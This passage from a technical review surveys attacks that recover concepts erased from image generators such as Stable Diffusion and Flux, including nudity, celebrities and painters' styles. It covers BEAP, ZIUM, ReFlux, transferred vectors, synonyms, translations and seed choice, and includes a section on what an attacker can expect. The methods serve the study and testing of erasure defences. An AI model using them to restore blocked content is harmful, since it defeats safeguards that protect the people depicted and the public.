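|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 6 | 32 | 60 | 95 | 99 | 28 |
| ESD | 46 | 55 | 61 | 99 | 95 | 69 |
| MACE | 12 | 2 | 22 | 86 | 97 | 42 |
| SPM | 46 | 60 | 68 | 96 | 99 | 72 |
| Receler | 26 | 61 | 70 | 97 | 99 | 55 |

BEAP averages 97.8% over the five methods, compared with 56.2% for UnlearnDiffAtk, which has access to the model's weights. BEAP used about 32 images per test prompt on average, counting each failed search as the full 100 images.

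These numbers need the same correction as Ring-A-Bell's, but the team never ran BEAP's prompts on the original model. With the unaltered prompts, the original model scored 50%. ESD and SPM both scored 46%, so by this test they had hardly erased anything, and a rise to 95% or 99% could come largely from better requests for the concept. UCE and MACE started much lower, at 6% and 12%, so their results are more informative.

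Repeated tries matter here too, because a 5% chance per picture would give a 99.4% success rate over 100 independent tries. The reported number of rounds differs between the two success criteria, which suggests that a search counted as successful once any of its pictures triggered the second detector. If so, that detector helped to choose the successful picture as well as to judge it. The study doesn't include the obvious control, 100 paraphrases written without feedback. Halving the batch to five prompts per round cut the success rate on UCE from 95% to 63%, but raising it to 15 also cut the rate, to 77%, which the team attributes to redundant paraphrases. Extra tries shouldn't hurt that much, so the results may be noisier than they appear from the averages.

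Unlike Ring-A-Bell, BEAP barely depends on having the erased model's encoder. When it built its hints with the encoder from Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead, its success rate stayed between 97% and 100% on the four methods tested. Even without hints, it averaged 94.6% over all five methods, so most of its success comes from the language model and the feedback.

A smaller experiment with golf balls gives cleaner evidence of evasion. The team wrote 50 prompts that named a golf ball, and the original model drew one for 98% of them, so a stronger request could hardly raise that figure. The Receler model drew none from the same prompts, but BEAP raised the rate to 92%, compared with 8% for Ring-A-Bell. Repeated tries, or golf balls assembled from simpler parts, may still account for some of this increase. UCE isn't a useful test here because it still drew golf balls for 88% of the plain prompts.

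Getting past a hosted service's filters is a different problem, because filters check prompts or finished images, while erasure changes what the model can readily generate.

BEAP's attacker has to know which concept to look for, and a provider may not announce what it has erased. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that erased concepts can be identified from a model's weights. Its method, TRACER, subtracts the original model's weights from those of the model with erased concepts, then looks for the words whose encodings best account for the difference. On models with five erased concepts, TRACER ranked all five at the top for each of four erasure methods. But it needs both sets of weights, so an attacker who can only send queries has to guess what was erased.

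### A "zero-shot" attack that needs the weights

ZIUM, the attack of Yook and colleagues, requires the erased model's weights the first time it is used on a concept and is "zero-shot" only after that. CLIP's image encoder processes a picture of the concept, and a captioning network turns the result into vectors that the erased model's text encoder accepts in place of words. The attacker trains the captioning network for 100 steps to reduce the erased model's denoising error on that picture, much as in concept inversion. The trained network can then convert a new picture of the same concept without further training.

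| Attack on ESD | Nudity | Van Gogh | Parachute | Minutes per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 49.2 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 80.2 | 36.0 | 48.0 | 24.4 |
| ZIUM, first use | 97.1 | 86.0 | 76.0 | 9.0 |
| ZIUM, reused | 84.5 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 0.2 |

The reused version takes about 12 seconds and does at least as well as UnlearnDiffAtk on all three concepts. But it does much worse than on first use, especially for Van Gogh's style. The nudity figures are inflated because the detector counts exposed feet, bellies and armpits as nudity.

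ZIUM also did well on AdvUnlearn, scoring 91.5% for nudity and 70% for churches, compared with 2.8% and zero for Ring-A-Bell. However, ZIUM is trained through the edited encoder, and its inputs are vectors that can't be typed as text. Each attack also starts from a picture that already shows the concept, so some of the recovered content may come from that picture rather than the model.

Deng and colleagues list both ZIUM and Ring-A-Bell as black-box attacks with query-only access, but neither fits that description. Ring-A-Bell builds its prompts without querying the erased model, and ZIUM needs that model's gradients.

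## Do prompts found against one erased model work on others?

Some do, mostly on models made from the same original model and mostly for broad concepts such as "dog". Learned vectors transfer more often than hard prompts. An attacker might want to reuse an input across erasure methods, concepts, or versions of Stable Diffusion, or on a generator with a different architecture. Researchers have thoroughly tested only transfer between erasure methods.

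### Between erasure methods

Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models*, used four methods (UCE, ESD, FMN and AC) to erase nine concepts, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The concepts were four objects (dog, English springer, car and jeep), two painters' styles, nudity and two celebrities. For each erased model, the team used UnlearnDiffAtk to find hard prompts and concept inversion to learn vectors, then tested both on the models from all four methods.

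The table gives success rates averaged over the nine concepts, calculated from the published figures. Rates in bold are for inputs tested on the model they came from.

| Input, and the model it came from | On UCE | On ESD | On FMN | On AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no attack | 2.4 | 5.7 | 33.8 | 10.7 |
| Hard prompt from UCE | **6.8** | 16.5 | 36.3 | 15.5 |
| Hard prompt from ESD | 7.7 | **16.6** | 35.7 | 16.9 |
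| Hard prompt from FMN | 2.6 | 10.6 | **34.5** | 11.6 |
| Hard prompt from AC | 3.0 | 14.9 | 33.8 | **22.0** |
| Learned vector from UCE | **62.9** | 37.8 | 38.1 | 52.7 |
| Learned vector from ESD | 50.9 | **60.5** | 54.3 | 67.9 |
| Learned vector from FMN | 25.4 | 42.4 | **80.5** | 60.0 |
| Learned vector from AC | 44.1 | 37.5 | 49.2 | **74.3** |
| Han and colleagues' vector, from the original model | 62.7 | 64.2 | 81.3 | 73.2 |

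Learned vectors still work on other erased models, but less often. They succeeded 69.6% of the time on the model they were learned from and 46.7% of the time on the other three, compared with 13.2% for no attack.

Han and colleagues also conclude that UnlearnDiffAtk transfers poorly, but their figures can't show this for most concepts because the prompts barely worked on the models they were found against. For Van Gogh's style, the success rate was zero on all four models. Zhang and colleagues had used the same attack on ESD and reached 32% for that style and 76% for nudity, where Han and colleagues got 13.5%, so the two set-ups must differ a lot.

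When the search found good prompts, they often worked on other erased models too. Prompts found against the ESD model to recover a dog succeeded 57% of the time on ESD, 37% on UCE and 62% on AC, while plain prompts succeeded 0% of the time on UCE and 12% on AC. On FMN, the found prompts did no better than plain ones (64% against 65%), so that result does not show transfer.

*The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* tested SubAttack's vectors in the same way, transferring them from ESD to FMN, UCE and SPM, and between four other pairs of erased models.

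Kolton and colleagues describe ReLAPSe as learning "transferable" strategies, by which the trained language model's skill carries over from one target picture to the next. Their results don't belong in the table because the reward comes from the model under attack, and they don't report trying prompts written for one erased model on another. Their figures instead compare how well the models resist a fresh attack. For nudity, ReLAPSe-M reached 95.77% on ESD, 50.00% on UCE, 7.04% on SalUn and zero on EraseDiff.

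### Searching on the original model

Han and colleagues' own attack never touches the erased model during the search. It starts from a public copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a few pictures of the concept, say a church:

1. Learn a vector that makes the copy draw churches, as in concept inversion.
2. Train the copy to treat that vector as if it meant nothing in particular.
3. Carry on searching from the current vector for one that still produces churches, and repeat.

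The second step minimises

$$\left\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_v,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_0,t)\right\rVert_2^2$$

where $c_v$ encodes "a photo of" followed by the learned vector and $c_0$ encodes "a photo of" alone. The gradient doesn't pass through the second prediction, which keeps the copy's idea of a neutral picture roughly where it was. In effect, the attacker plays the part of the eraser, and each round pushes the vector further from the concept's name.

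The resulting vectors averaged 70.3% over the four erased models, about the same as vectors learned on each erased model. The attack also worked on a wider set of painters and celebrities. It averaged 31.0% to 48.1% for three painters, depending on the erasure method, and 57.6% to 81.3% for five celebrities. The unaltered prompts averaged under 2%.

The search returns a series of candidate vectors, and Han and colleagues do not say how to pick the one that transfers without testing candidates on the erased model. If they picked the best one after testing, the 70.3% partly reflects those extra tries.

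### Between concepts

None of these studies tested whether tokens that recover churches also recover parachutes when put in front of a parachute prompt. The test would take few resources and would be useful, because tokens that worked for both would suggest a general weakness in the erasure method.

The closest result comes from models with nothing erased. *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (2024) searched for suffixes that make a prompt for one thing produce a picture of another. A suffix built to turn a person into a bird also worked on other starting subjects, and the best such suffix scored 99%. Because the target stayed the same, this shows that a suffix can work with different prompts but is little evidence about whether suffixes transfer between erased concepts.

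### Between versions of Stable Diffusion

Zhang and colleagues took nudity prompts found on ESD, built on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tried them on later versions. On the unerased Stable Diffusion 2.1, UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts succeeded 54.87% of the time and P4D's 46.02%. They also tried FMN models built on three versions:

| Prompts from ESD on version 1.4 | FMN on 1.4 | FMN on 2.0 | FMN on 2.1 |
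|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | 83.80 | 40.84 | 47.18 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 81.69 | 39.44 | 49.30 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop on version 2.0 to its filtered training data.

These numbers are much weaker evidence than they look. FMN on version 1.4 produced nudity for 88.03% of the unaltered I2P prompts, according to the baseline that Kolton and colleagues cite, so the transferred prompts did slightly worse than the unaltered ones. There are no such baselines for FMN on 2.0 and 2.1, and the unmodified version 2.1 has no erasure to evade. The denominators also seem to differ. The 54.87% figure is 62 of the 113 prompts that had failed unaltered on ESD, while the FMN figures fit counts out of all 142.

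Prompts found against one erased model have not been shown to work on erased models of a different version. *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* reports transfer scores of 66.8% for version 1.4 and 50.4% for version 2.1, but for models without erasure.

### Why do some inputs transfer?

One possible reason prompts transfer is that UCE, ESD, FMN and AC all leave the CLIP text encoder unchanged, so the erased models share it. Defenses applied to the encoder also appear to transfer. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), an encoder edited to erase dogs still suppressed them when the researchers attached it to separately fine-tuned denoisers, though the evidence is sample pictures.

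A shared encoder makes transfer possible but does not by itself explain why it succeeds on one model and fails on another. Han and colleagues' vector for a jeep, found against FMN, scored 85% on ESD, 88% on AC and 0% on UCE, although all three models used the same encoder.

If this explanation is right, changing the encoder should also make prompts transfer less well. Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 use a different encoder, OpenCLIP, whose token embeddings have 1,024 numbers instead of 768, so a vector learned on version 1.4 can't be used with them. Hard prompts can still be used because the vocabulary is the same, but Zhang and colleagues' experiment can't isolate the encoder's effect because it also changed the denoiser and the training data.

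The erased models are also all modest edits of the same model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Any route to a concept that an edit missed should therefore still work in the original, and Pham and colleagues found that vectors learned on erased models did work there. But if shared weights were enough for vectors to transfer, those learned on the original should also work on the erased models. In Han and colleagues' control without the repeated erasing, they mostly failed except on AC.

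That failure fits a more specific explanation, that these methods all target the concept's name and leave some of the same nearby inputs untouched. A vector learned on the original model probably stays too close to the name, and pushing it away helped in both Han and colleagues' search and Weng and colleagues' noise experiment. Li and colleagues illustrate ESD in a similar way. In their drawing, which is not based on measurements, redirecting "nudity" removes one cluster of related meanings and leaves a neighbouring cluster in place.

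Vectors don't work equally well on every model, however, so the leftover inputs seem to overlap between models without being identical. A Van Gogh vector from ESD scored 81% on AC, better than the 44% for AC's own vector, while the AC vector scored only 3% on ESD. One possible explanation is that ESD blocks a wider area around the name, so an input that gets past ESD tends to get past AC too. The averages fit this explanation, since vectors from ESD succeeded on other models 57.7% of the time, compared with about 43% for vectors from each of the other three methods.

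### Does any of this reach Flux?

Flux is a family of generators from the company Black Forest Labs. Instead of predicting noise, it predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move the latent along a nearly straight path from noise to picture. This is the "rectified flow" in the name of its model type, the rectified flow transformer. Jiang, Fan and colleagues, in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, describe two other differences that matter for recovery attacks:

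- Most of the text information comes from T5, whose output for a prompt can be nearly 18 times as large as CLIP's. Flux also contains the same type of CLIP encoder as Stable Diffusion 1.4, but uses it only for a coarse summary of the prompt. Optimising the CLIP embeddings had a negligible effect on the picture.
- Flux has no separate cross-attention layers. It joins the text and image vectors into one sequence and runs attention over the whole of it.

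Changing the encoder from CLIP to T5 hurts Ring-A-Bell. Jiang and colleagues built its concept vector for nudity from 50 prompt pairs and looked up the five nearest single words. With CLIP, all five were closely related to nudity, while with T5 they included "according" and "leader". Matching a vector to single words is a crude test of T5, which depends heavily on context, but the result suggests that the vector would do little to guide the search.

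However, erasure on Flux is still open to attack. Each word has its own columns in the joint attention map, and the erasure methods that Jiang and colleagues examined lower the attention values in the erased concept's columns. Their attack, ReFlux, raises those values again.

Simply maximising that attention ruins the picture. Attention weights come from a softmax, so they can approach 1 but never reach it, and the optimiser keeps inflating the scores behind them while the gradient shrinks towards zero. ReFlux therefore adds a penalty on large attention weights and a term that keeps attention spread out. It also trains the velocity prediction towards

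$$v_\theta(x_t,t)+\eta\left[v_\theta(x_t,c,t)-v_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)\right]$$

with $c$ the concept's name and $\eta=3$. This is ESD's objective with the minus sign turned into a plus. A last term keeps the rest of the picture stable. In a test on 50 celebrities, the velocity term alone restored a recognisable likeness 67.1% of the time, and the full method 92.4%.

ReFlux trains 3.57 MB of add-on parameters for 200 steps, so it isn't a recovery attack in the strict sense. But its velocity target comes from the model's own response to the concept's name, so the objection that it teaches the concept from outside pictures applies less to it than to ordinary fine-tuning.

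Jiang and colleagues tested 109 I2P prompts for nudity. EraseAnything is an erasure method designed for Flux, and ConceptPrune removes selected neurons.

| Flux model | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | ReFlux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.04 | 40.36 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| AC | 32.11 | 27.50 | 85.32 | 87.16 |
| ESD, strength 1 | 21.10 | 11.01 | 76.14 | 86.24 |
| EraseAnything | 29.35 | 29.35 | 82.57 | 88.99 |
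| MACE | 30.27 | 32.11 | 79.81 | 85.32 |
| ConceptPrune | 10.09 | 11.92 | 64.22 | 72.47 |

The paper claims that attacks built for Stable Diffusion perform poorly on Flux. This holds for Ring-A-Bell, which did no better than the plain prompts on most of these models. UnlearnDiffAtk's results are hard to reconcile with the claim, because it scored 76.14% on ESD with Flux, almost exactly what Zhang and colleagues reported for ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

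Jiang and colleagues argue in the supplement to *Erased, But Not Forgotten* that UnlearnDiffAtk often produces distorted images on Flux, which the detector still flags as nude. This is plausible, and raters in their user study preferred ReFlux's images, but the paper gives no count of how many successes were distorted. For Van Gogh's style, UnlearnDiffAtk does look weak, at 2% on ESD and 24% on AC by the top-1 standard. ReFlux scored 4% and 20%, so switching to it didn't help much. Without a score for the original Flux, it isn't clear how often the classifier would recognise the style even before erasure.

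Weak erasure may also make every attack on Flux look more effective than it is. *Erased but Not Forgotten: How Backdoors Compromise Concept Erasure* (2025), a different paper despite the similar title, counted exposed body parts in images generated from 931 I2P prompts with no recovery attack. After erasure with ESD, the count was 275 on Flux and 197 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. After erasure with UCE, it was 245 on Flux and 83 on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

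All of these Flux experiments adapted an attack and ran it from scratch. Jiang and colleagues don't report trying prompts found against an erased Stable Diffusion model on an erased Flux model, so that form of transfer is still untested.

### What an attacker or a developer can expect

An attacker without the erased model's weights has the best chance when the target derives from a public model such as Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attacker can then use the public model as a substitute, and a vector learned on it has a good chance of working if the service accepts custom embeddings. If the service accepts only text, the attacker has to rely on hard prompts, which transfer fairly often for dogs but almost never for celebrities or painters' styles. Trying prompts from several source models takes little effort, so even a low success rate may be enough for someone who needs only one picture.

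A developer who tests a new model against a stored list of old recovery prompts learns something if one succeeds, but little if they all fail. On a model with jeeps erased by UCE, Han and colleagues' vector from FMN scored 0%, while a vector learned on the UCE model itself scored 99%. Hard prompts can also give misleadingly low scores. On AC's jeep model, prompts from UCE scored 0% and prompts from ESD 13%, but a fresh search on the AC model reached 61%. A stored list is useful for catching old faults that return after an update, but to learn whether the new model resists attack, the developer has to run the search again on that model.

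## Do ordinary synonyms, paraphrases and translations recover erased concepts?

Synonyms and added description recover erased concepts fairly often, and narrower terms usually do. Translations into European languages have mostly failed. Anyone can try these inputs, because they need no search and no access to the model's weights. The evidence comes from versions of Stable Diffusion with CLIP-type text encoders, and it is much stronger for some kinds of wording than for others.

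### How far an erasure spreads

In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set two standards for erasure that are hard to meet together. It should also block synonyms of the target phrase (generality), and it should leave unrelated concepts alone (specificity).

A simplified version of UCE shows why they conflict. Suppose the edit has one vector to erase, $c$, with replacement $c_*$, and replace UCE's list of preserved concepts with a plain penalty, $\lambda\lVert W-W^{\mathrm{old}}\rVert^2$, on changing the matrix. Solving for $W$ gives its output for any other wording, $c'$:

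$$Wc'=W^{\mathrm{old}}c'+\frac{c\cdot c'}{\lambda+\lVert c\rVert^2}\,W^{\mathrm{old}}(c_*-c)$$

The edit shifts every wording in the same direction, by an amount that depends on its overlap with the erased vector. If the vectors have equal length and $\lambda$ is small, a wording's shift as a fraction of the erased word's shift equals their cosine similarity. If "chapel" has a similarity of 0.7 to "church" and "castle" has 0.6, "chapel" gets 70% of the shift that "church" gets, and "castle" gets 60%. If 70% isn't enough to stop the model from generating chapels, a stronger edit will also shift "castle" further. Adding "castle" to the preserved list protects it, but tends to reduce the shift in "chapel" as well, because the two vectors overlap.

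CLIP mixes information between the words in a prompt, so an edit aimed only at the vector for a concept's name misses the information about that concept in the other vectors. When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" in an encoded prompt with the vector for the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore first changes how the model processes the surrounding words, so that the words around "airplane" act as they would around "sky". It then trains small add-on matrices to suppress attention to the name itself.

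Fine-tuning has no equally simple formula. It can change many layers at once, so researchers have to measure how far the effect spreads. Adding training prompts should help most when they vary the wording of the concept itself. AC's prompts, however, vary the scene but keep the painter's name.

### Synonyms and descriptions

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, a benchmark of over 100 concepts, and uses it to test five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each concept has more than ten prompts, from simple to elaborate, and each prompt produces ten images. The table gives the percentage of images in which CLIP recognised the requested thing, averaged over ten erased objects.

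| Model | Erased object, by name | Synonyms | Similar objects that should survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 |

Synonyms recovered erased concepts better than the concepts' names did on every erased model, and more than four times as well on AdvUnlearn. Some of the synonyms are narrower terms, though, such as "kitten" and "tabby" for "cat".

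UCE spared similar objects almost completely, but synonyms still produced the erased object at three-quarters of their original rate, as the formula would suggest for an edit with little spread. The other four methods damaged similar objects about as much as each other, yet their synonym rates run from 20% to 50.5%, so more damage evidently doesn't guarantee wider erasure. Amara and colleagues suggest that Receler did best because its training includes adversarial prompts. On artists, however, Receler did worse than MACE both at blocking related wordings (45.3% against 36.7%) and at preserving similar artists (22.8% against 49.2%).

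MACE looks far better in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025), which uses the ten everyday classes of the CIFAR-10 image collection. Its rate rose only from 8.49% with the class name to 10.53% with synonyms. EraseBench's more elaborate prompts may explain part of the difference, and the choice of synonyms surely matters too. A developer could make a method look robust to rewording by testing it only on close synonyms and short prompts.

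A description can also imply a concept without naming it. In *RealEra*, Liu, An and colleagues (2024) show that a MACE model with "airplane" erased still drew one when the prompt named a particular cargo aircraft and described it taking off from an airport. They call this "concept residue" and describe earlier methods as, to some extent, word-level erasure. This is only one example, and its prompt combines a narrower term with a suggestive scene, so it doesn't show which of them led the model to draw the airplane.

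### Narrower terms and added adjectives

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) tested six erasure methods (UCE, RECE, MACE, SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn) with a benchmark called SEE, which covers 79 everyday objects in 11 broad categories. Each object has 64 prompts, one with its name alone and 63 that add a size, colour, material or a combination of these, such as "small red wooden car". That makes 5,056 prompts, with four images for each.

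After the object was erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4, CLIP still recognised it in 23% to 34% of images, compared with 93% for the original model. The prompts all included the object's name, but they recovered the object more often as their wording moved further from the bare name. In the sample pictures, models that no longer drew a bird for the prompt "a bird" still drew one when the prompt asked for a red bird, so testing only the bare name would miss these recoveries.

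Erasing a broad category had far less effect. For example, Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle" and then prompted for cars, bicycles and other vehicles, with and without adjectives. CLIP recognised a vehicle in 91.6% to 95.4% of images, depending on the erasure method, compared with 95.7% before erasure. The rate stayed above 80% for all six methods in seven of the 11 categories in the published table (eight in the paper's text). The effect was larger for kitchen items, where the rate fell from 94.5% to between 58.9% and 66.1%.

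How much of this counts as failure is debatable. A developer who wants no vehicles shouldn't rely on erasing one word, and it isn't clear what erasing "indoor", another of the categories, should remove. But someone who erases a broad term and tests only that term will get a misleading result.

The obvious remedy is to list the narrower terms and erase them too, although a list covers only the relationships that somebody thought to include. Saha and colleagues tried this with the 63 adjective variants of each object. When they erased the variants all at once, models still drew couches and teddy bears. Erasing them one after another worked better. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) instead groups related concepts under a broader term and erases each group jointly, and it reports a better balance between erasure and image quality.

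SEE doesn't test the opposite direction, such as asking for "a vehicle" after erasing "car". Success would be hard to define, since a car and a bus are both reasonable answers to that prompt.

### Translations

The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covers 33 concepts: ten painters' styles, ten cartoon characters, ten celebrities and three kinds of unsafe content. A language model wrote about 10,000 English prompts for each concept. Moon and colleagues translated 1,000 of them into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese, and tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the percentage of images that contained the requested painter's style. The last column gives results for Ring-A-Bell, the attack that searches with the text encoder alone.

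| Model | English | Average of five translations | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8 | 43.8 | 33.9 |
| AC | 41.3 | 23.5 | 23.1 |
| UCE | 36.3 | 20.1 | 20.6 |
| SLD | 21.3 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| SA | 19.9 | 10.3 | 13.5 |
| MACE | 19.6 | 7.5 | 9.9 |
| ESD | 9.8 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| Receler | 3.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

A vision-language model judged these images, and it was right about 82.5% of the time in a separate test on art styles, so small differences mean little.

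Translated prompts succeeded less often than English ones on every model, including the original. CLIP learned mainly from English captions, so a translation can fail because CLIP encodes it poorly. But this doesn't account for the whole drop. After erasure with UCE, the model kept 57% of the original model's success rate with English prompts and 46% with translations. The percentage was lower with translations for all seven erasure methods, so there was no sign that translation gets around the erasure.

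This is less reassuring than it seems, because a painter's name stays much the same in all five languages. A French prompt for "Van Gogh" still contains the erased tokens. Ordinary nouns would be a much better test, since "church" becomes "église" or "Kirche", but the benchmark deliberately leaves out everyday objects. Mickey Mouse provides some evidence, because Italians call him Topolino. The original model drew him for 34% of Italian prompts, compared with 63% to 78% in the other four languages. After erasure with UCE, the Italian rate was 0.3%, so if the translations used "Topolino", the different name didn't recover the erased character.

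With AC, recovery of celebrities did clearly increase, from 2.2% with English prompts to 12.8% with translations. Two of the ten celebrities account for nearly two-thirds of the successes with translations. Their names presumably didn't change, so the different words around them may alone have weakened the erasure.

An apparent increase for MACE on cartoon characters, from 5.0% to 5.7%, looks like a copying error. In the French, German and Italian results, MACE's figures for the ten characters are identical to its figures for the ten painters. In Spanish and Portuguese, where the figures differ, the character averages are 3.7% and 3.3%, both lower than in English.

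All five languages use the Latin alphabet, so the results may not carry over to Arabic or Japanese. If the text encoder handles a language poorly, prompts in that language can recover less of an erased concept, but the original model is also less able to draw what they describe. An encoder that covered more languages would make translated prompts more useful to both ordinary users and attackers, unless the erasure also extended to those languages.

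### What wider erasure costs

RealEra is designed to extend erasure beyond a concept's name without a list of synonyms. It adds random changes to the name's encoding, within set limits on distance and cosine similarity, and redirects the resulting vectors to a replacement along with the name. It also samples vectors further away and trains the model to respond to them as it did before. Liu and colleagues found that sending all the nearby vectors to the same replacement damaged the model, so they allowed each to land anywhere in a small area around it.

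The method assumes that the distance between two encodings reflects how much their meanings differ. But a random vector near "airplane" need not correspond to any phrase, and a description of an airport scene could lie outside the method's limits. Nearby vectors can also represent concepts the model should keep.

Moon and colleagues measured this damage using 100 words for each erased concept that CLIP rates as closely related to it. For cartoon characters, the original model drew the requested thing in 57.8% of images. After erasure, that fell to 50.3% with UCE, 37.1% with Receler and 32.9% with ESD. With Pikachu erased, the Receler model drew a banana, which shares little with Pikachu except its colour, in only one of ten images, compared with eight for the original.

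UCE left the characters themselves in only 3.4% of images, compared with 4.7% for ESD, and did less damage to related words. But it was among the weaker methods at erasing painters' styles. AC trains on varied prompts and ESD on the concept's name, yet AC left more of the painters' styles, so varied prompts don't guarantee better results. According to Moon and colleagues' figures, AC took about 15 minutes to erase each painter and ESD took 106, so the amount of training may explain some of that difference.

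Protecting similar concepts can undo the erasure. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and gradually added tigers, panthers and similar animals to the concepts to preserve, images of those animals improved, but cats began to return. This fits the overlap in the UCE formula, although the evidence is sample pictures. By contrast, erasing a concept together with its paraphrases raised a score for lack of visual distortion from 71.9% to 78.3%.

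In SEE, Saha and colleagues also found that an erased object's attributes often moved to another object in the same image. For example, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. Attributes moved in 52% to 61% of images after erasure, compared with 35% before.

### Ordinary wording compared with optimised prompts

In Moon and colleagues' tests on painters' styles, ordinary English prompts recovered the styles more often than Ring-A-Bell's prompts on all seven erased models. But Ring-A-Bell also produced the styles less often on the original model, and after allowing for that, the two did about equally well against most erasure methods. Ring-A-Bell produced unsafe content more often than ordinary prompts on every erased model, but also on the original, where its rate was 79.6% compared with 64.7%.

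This comparison doesn't cover attacks that can read the erased model. Ordinary wording also takes no computing to find, and Komaei Koma and colleagues note that simple gibberish filters can catch many optimised prompts but tend to let readable ones through. However, it gives the attacker less control, since a narrower term brings back one kind of aeroplane and may not produce the picture they wanted.

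All three benchmarks leave open whether misspellings recover erased concepts. A misspelt "church" breaks into different tokens, so whether erasure still applies depends on the embedding the encoder produces from them. The original model might not generate a church from the misspelling either, so a fair test would have to check that first.

These benchmarks also don't show whether newer generators are more vulnerable to paraphrase, because they all use Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 or 2.1. An encoder such as T5 should follow long descriptions better than CLIP does, which would help a user describe an erased object without naming it. But it might also place different descriptions of the same thing closer together, which would help erasure spread between them. Researchers could test this by running the same paraphrases on original and erased versions of models with each type of encoder, then comparing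 how often each erased model produces the concept relative to its original.

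## Can an erased concept return through images or noise instead of words?

Erased concepts do return through images and noise, often more readily than through words. These results are harder to interpret because an input picture of a church can itself supply the church that appears in the output.

### Ways in besides the prompt

At every step the denoiser receives the encoded prompt, the step number and the current latent. Methods such as ESD and UCE change how the model responds to the prompt, but ordinary image-editing tools also give users control over the latent and over how the sampler uses the predictions:

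- With a starting image, the tool compresses the user's picture to a latent, adds some noise, and lets the sampler continue from there.
- With a masked region, the tool keeps part of a picture fixed and has the denoiser fill in the rest. The walls around a hole can suggest that a church belongs in it.
- The initial noise influences the composition, and anyone running the model can choose it.
- A user can also stop the sampler partway, change the intermediate latent, and carry on.
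- The sampler can combine noise predictions for several prompts, adding some and subtracting others.

For a starting image, the noisy latent is

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $z_0$ is the compressed picture and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises. A small $t$ therefore keeps most of the picture.

If the latent still shows a spire and a long roof, and the user leaves the prompt empty, the guidance bracket is zero and the sampler uses only the no-prompt prediction $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$. ESD's objective trains the response to the word "church" and has no term for this prediction, so the denoiser may keep denoising the spire. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* describes ACE, a method that also trains the no-prompt prediction to keep erased concepts from returning during image editing.

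### Return under random noise

The mildest test changes only the seed. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* took 200 nudity prompts from a benchmark called Six-CD and ran each one with the benchmark's fixed seed, then with 20 random seeds. The table gives the percentage of images that a detector flagged. The last column shows how often prompts that passed with the fixed seed failed with other seeds.

| Model | Fixed seed | 20 random seeds | Other seeds, after passing |
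|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5 | 85.2 | 70 |
| FMN | 76.0 | 81.1 | 55 |
| UCE | 35.5 | 33.5 | 25 |
| MACE | 30.5 | 30.9 | 22 |
| Receler | 19.5 | 17.3 | 12 |
| ESD | 14.0 | 12.8 | 7 |
| SalUn | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1 |

The first two columns are close, so testing many prompts with one seed gives roughly the right overall rate. One seed is much less reliable for judging a single prompt. If every prompt that passed on ESD had a 7% chance of failing on each new seed, about 77% of them would fail at least once in 20 tries. The real share is probably lower, because some prompts are more likely to fail than others. The published counts imply that prompts that failed with ESD's fixed seed also failed in about half of their other images.

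Even the original model, which had nothing erased, produced no nudity for 31 of the 200 prompts with the fixed seed. With other seeds, those 31 prompts produced nudity 70% of the time.

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* attributes the return of erased concepts to how developers train for erasure. They can run only a few updates and draw the noise for them at random, so training rarely reaches the noise that still produces the concept. The paper's method generates images from 20 noise samples, scores them with a classifier, and trains on the four worst. This cut the 20-seed rate from 12.8% to 5.0% on ESD and from 12.3% to 1.5% on ACE.

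Lu and colleagues also add fresh noise during sampling, but their theoretical argument for why this works assumes that traces of the concept remain.

### Finding the noise behind a picture

Testing with random seeds shows how often a user might see an erased concept by chance. Diffusion inversion starts from a particular image and works backwards to the initial noise from which the model would generate it.

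The method relies on DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh randomness after the start. Each step has the form

$$z_{t-1}=a_tz_t+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$$

where the noise schedule fixes $a_t$ and $b_t$. Solving for the noisier latent gives

$$z_t=\frac{z_{t-1}-b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)}{a_t}$$

Because $z_t$ is unknown and appears on both sides of the equation, DDIM inversion gives the denoiser $z_{t-1}$ instead. A refinement called ReNoise feeds the resulting estimate of $z_t$ back into the denoiser and repeats the calculation.

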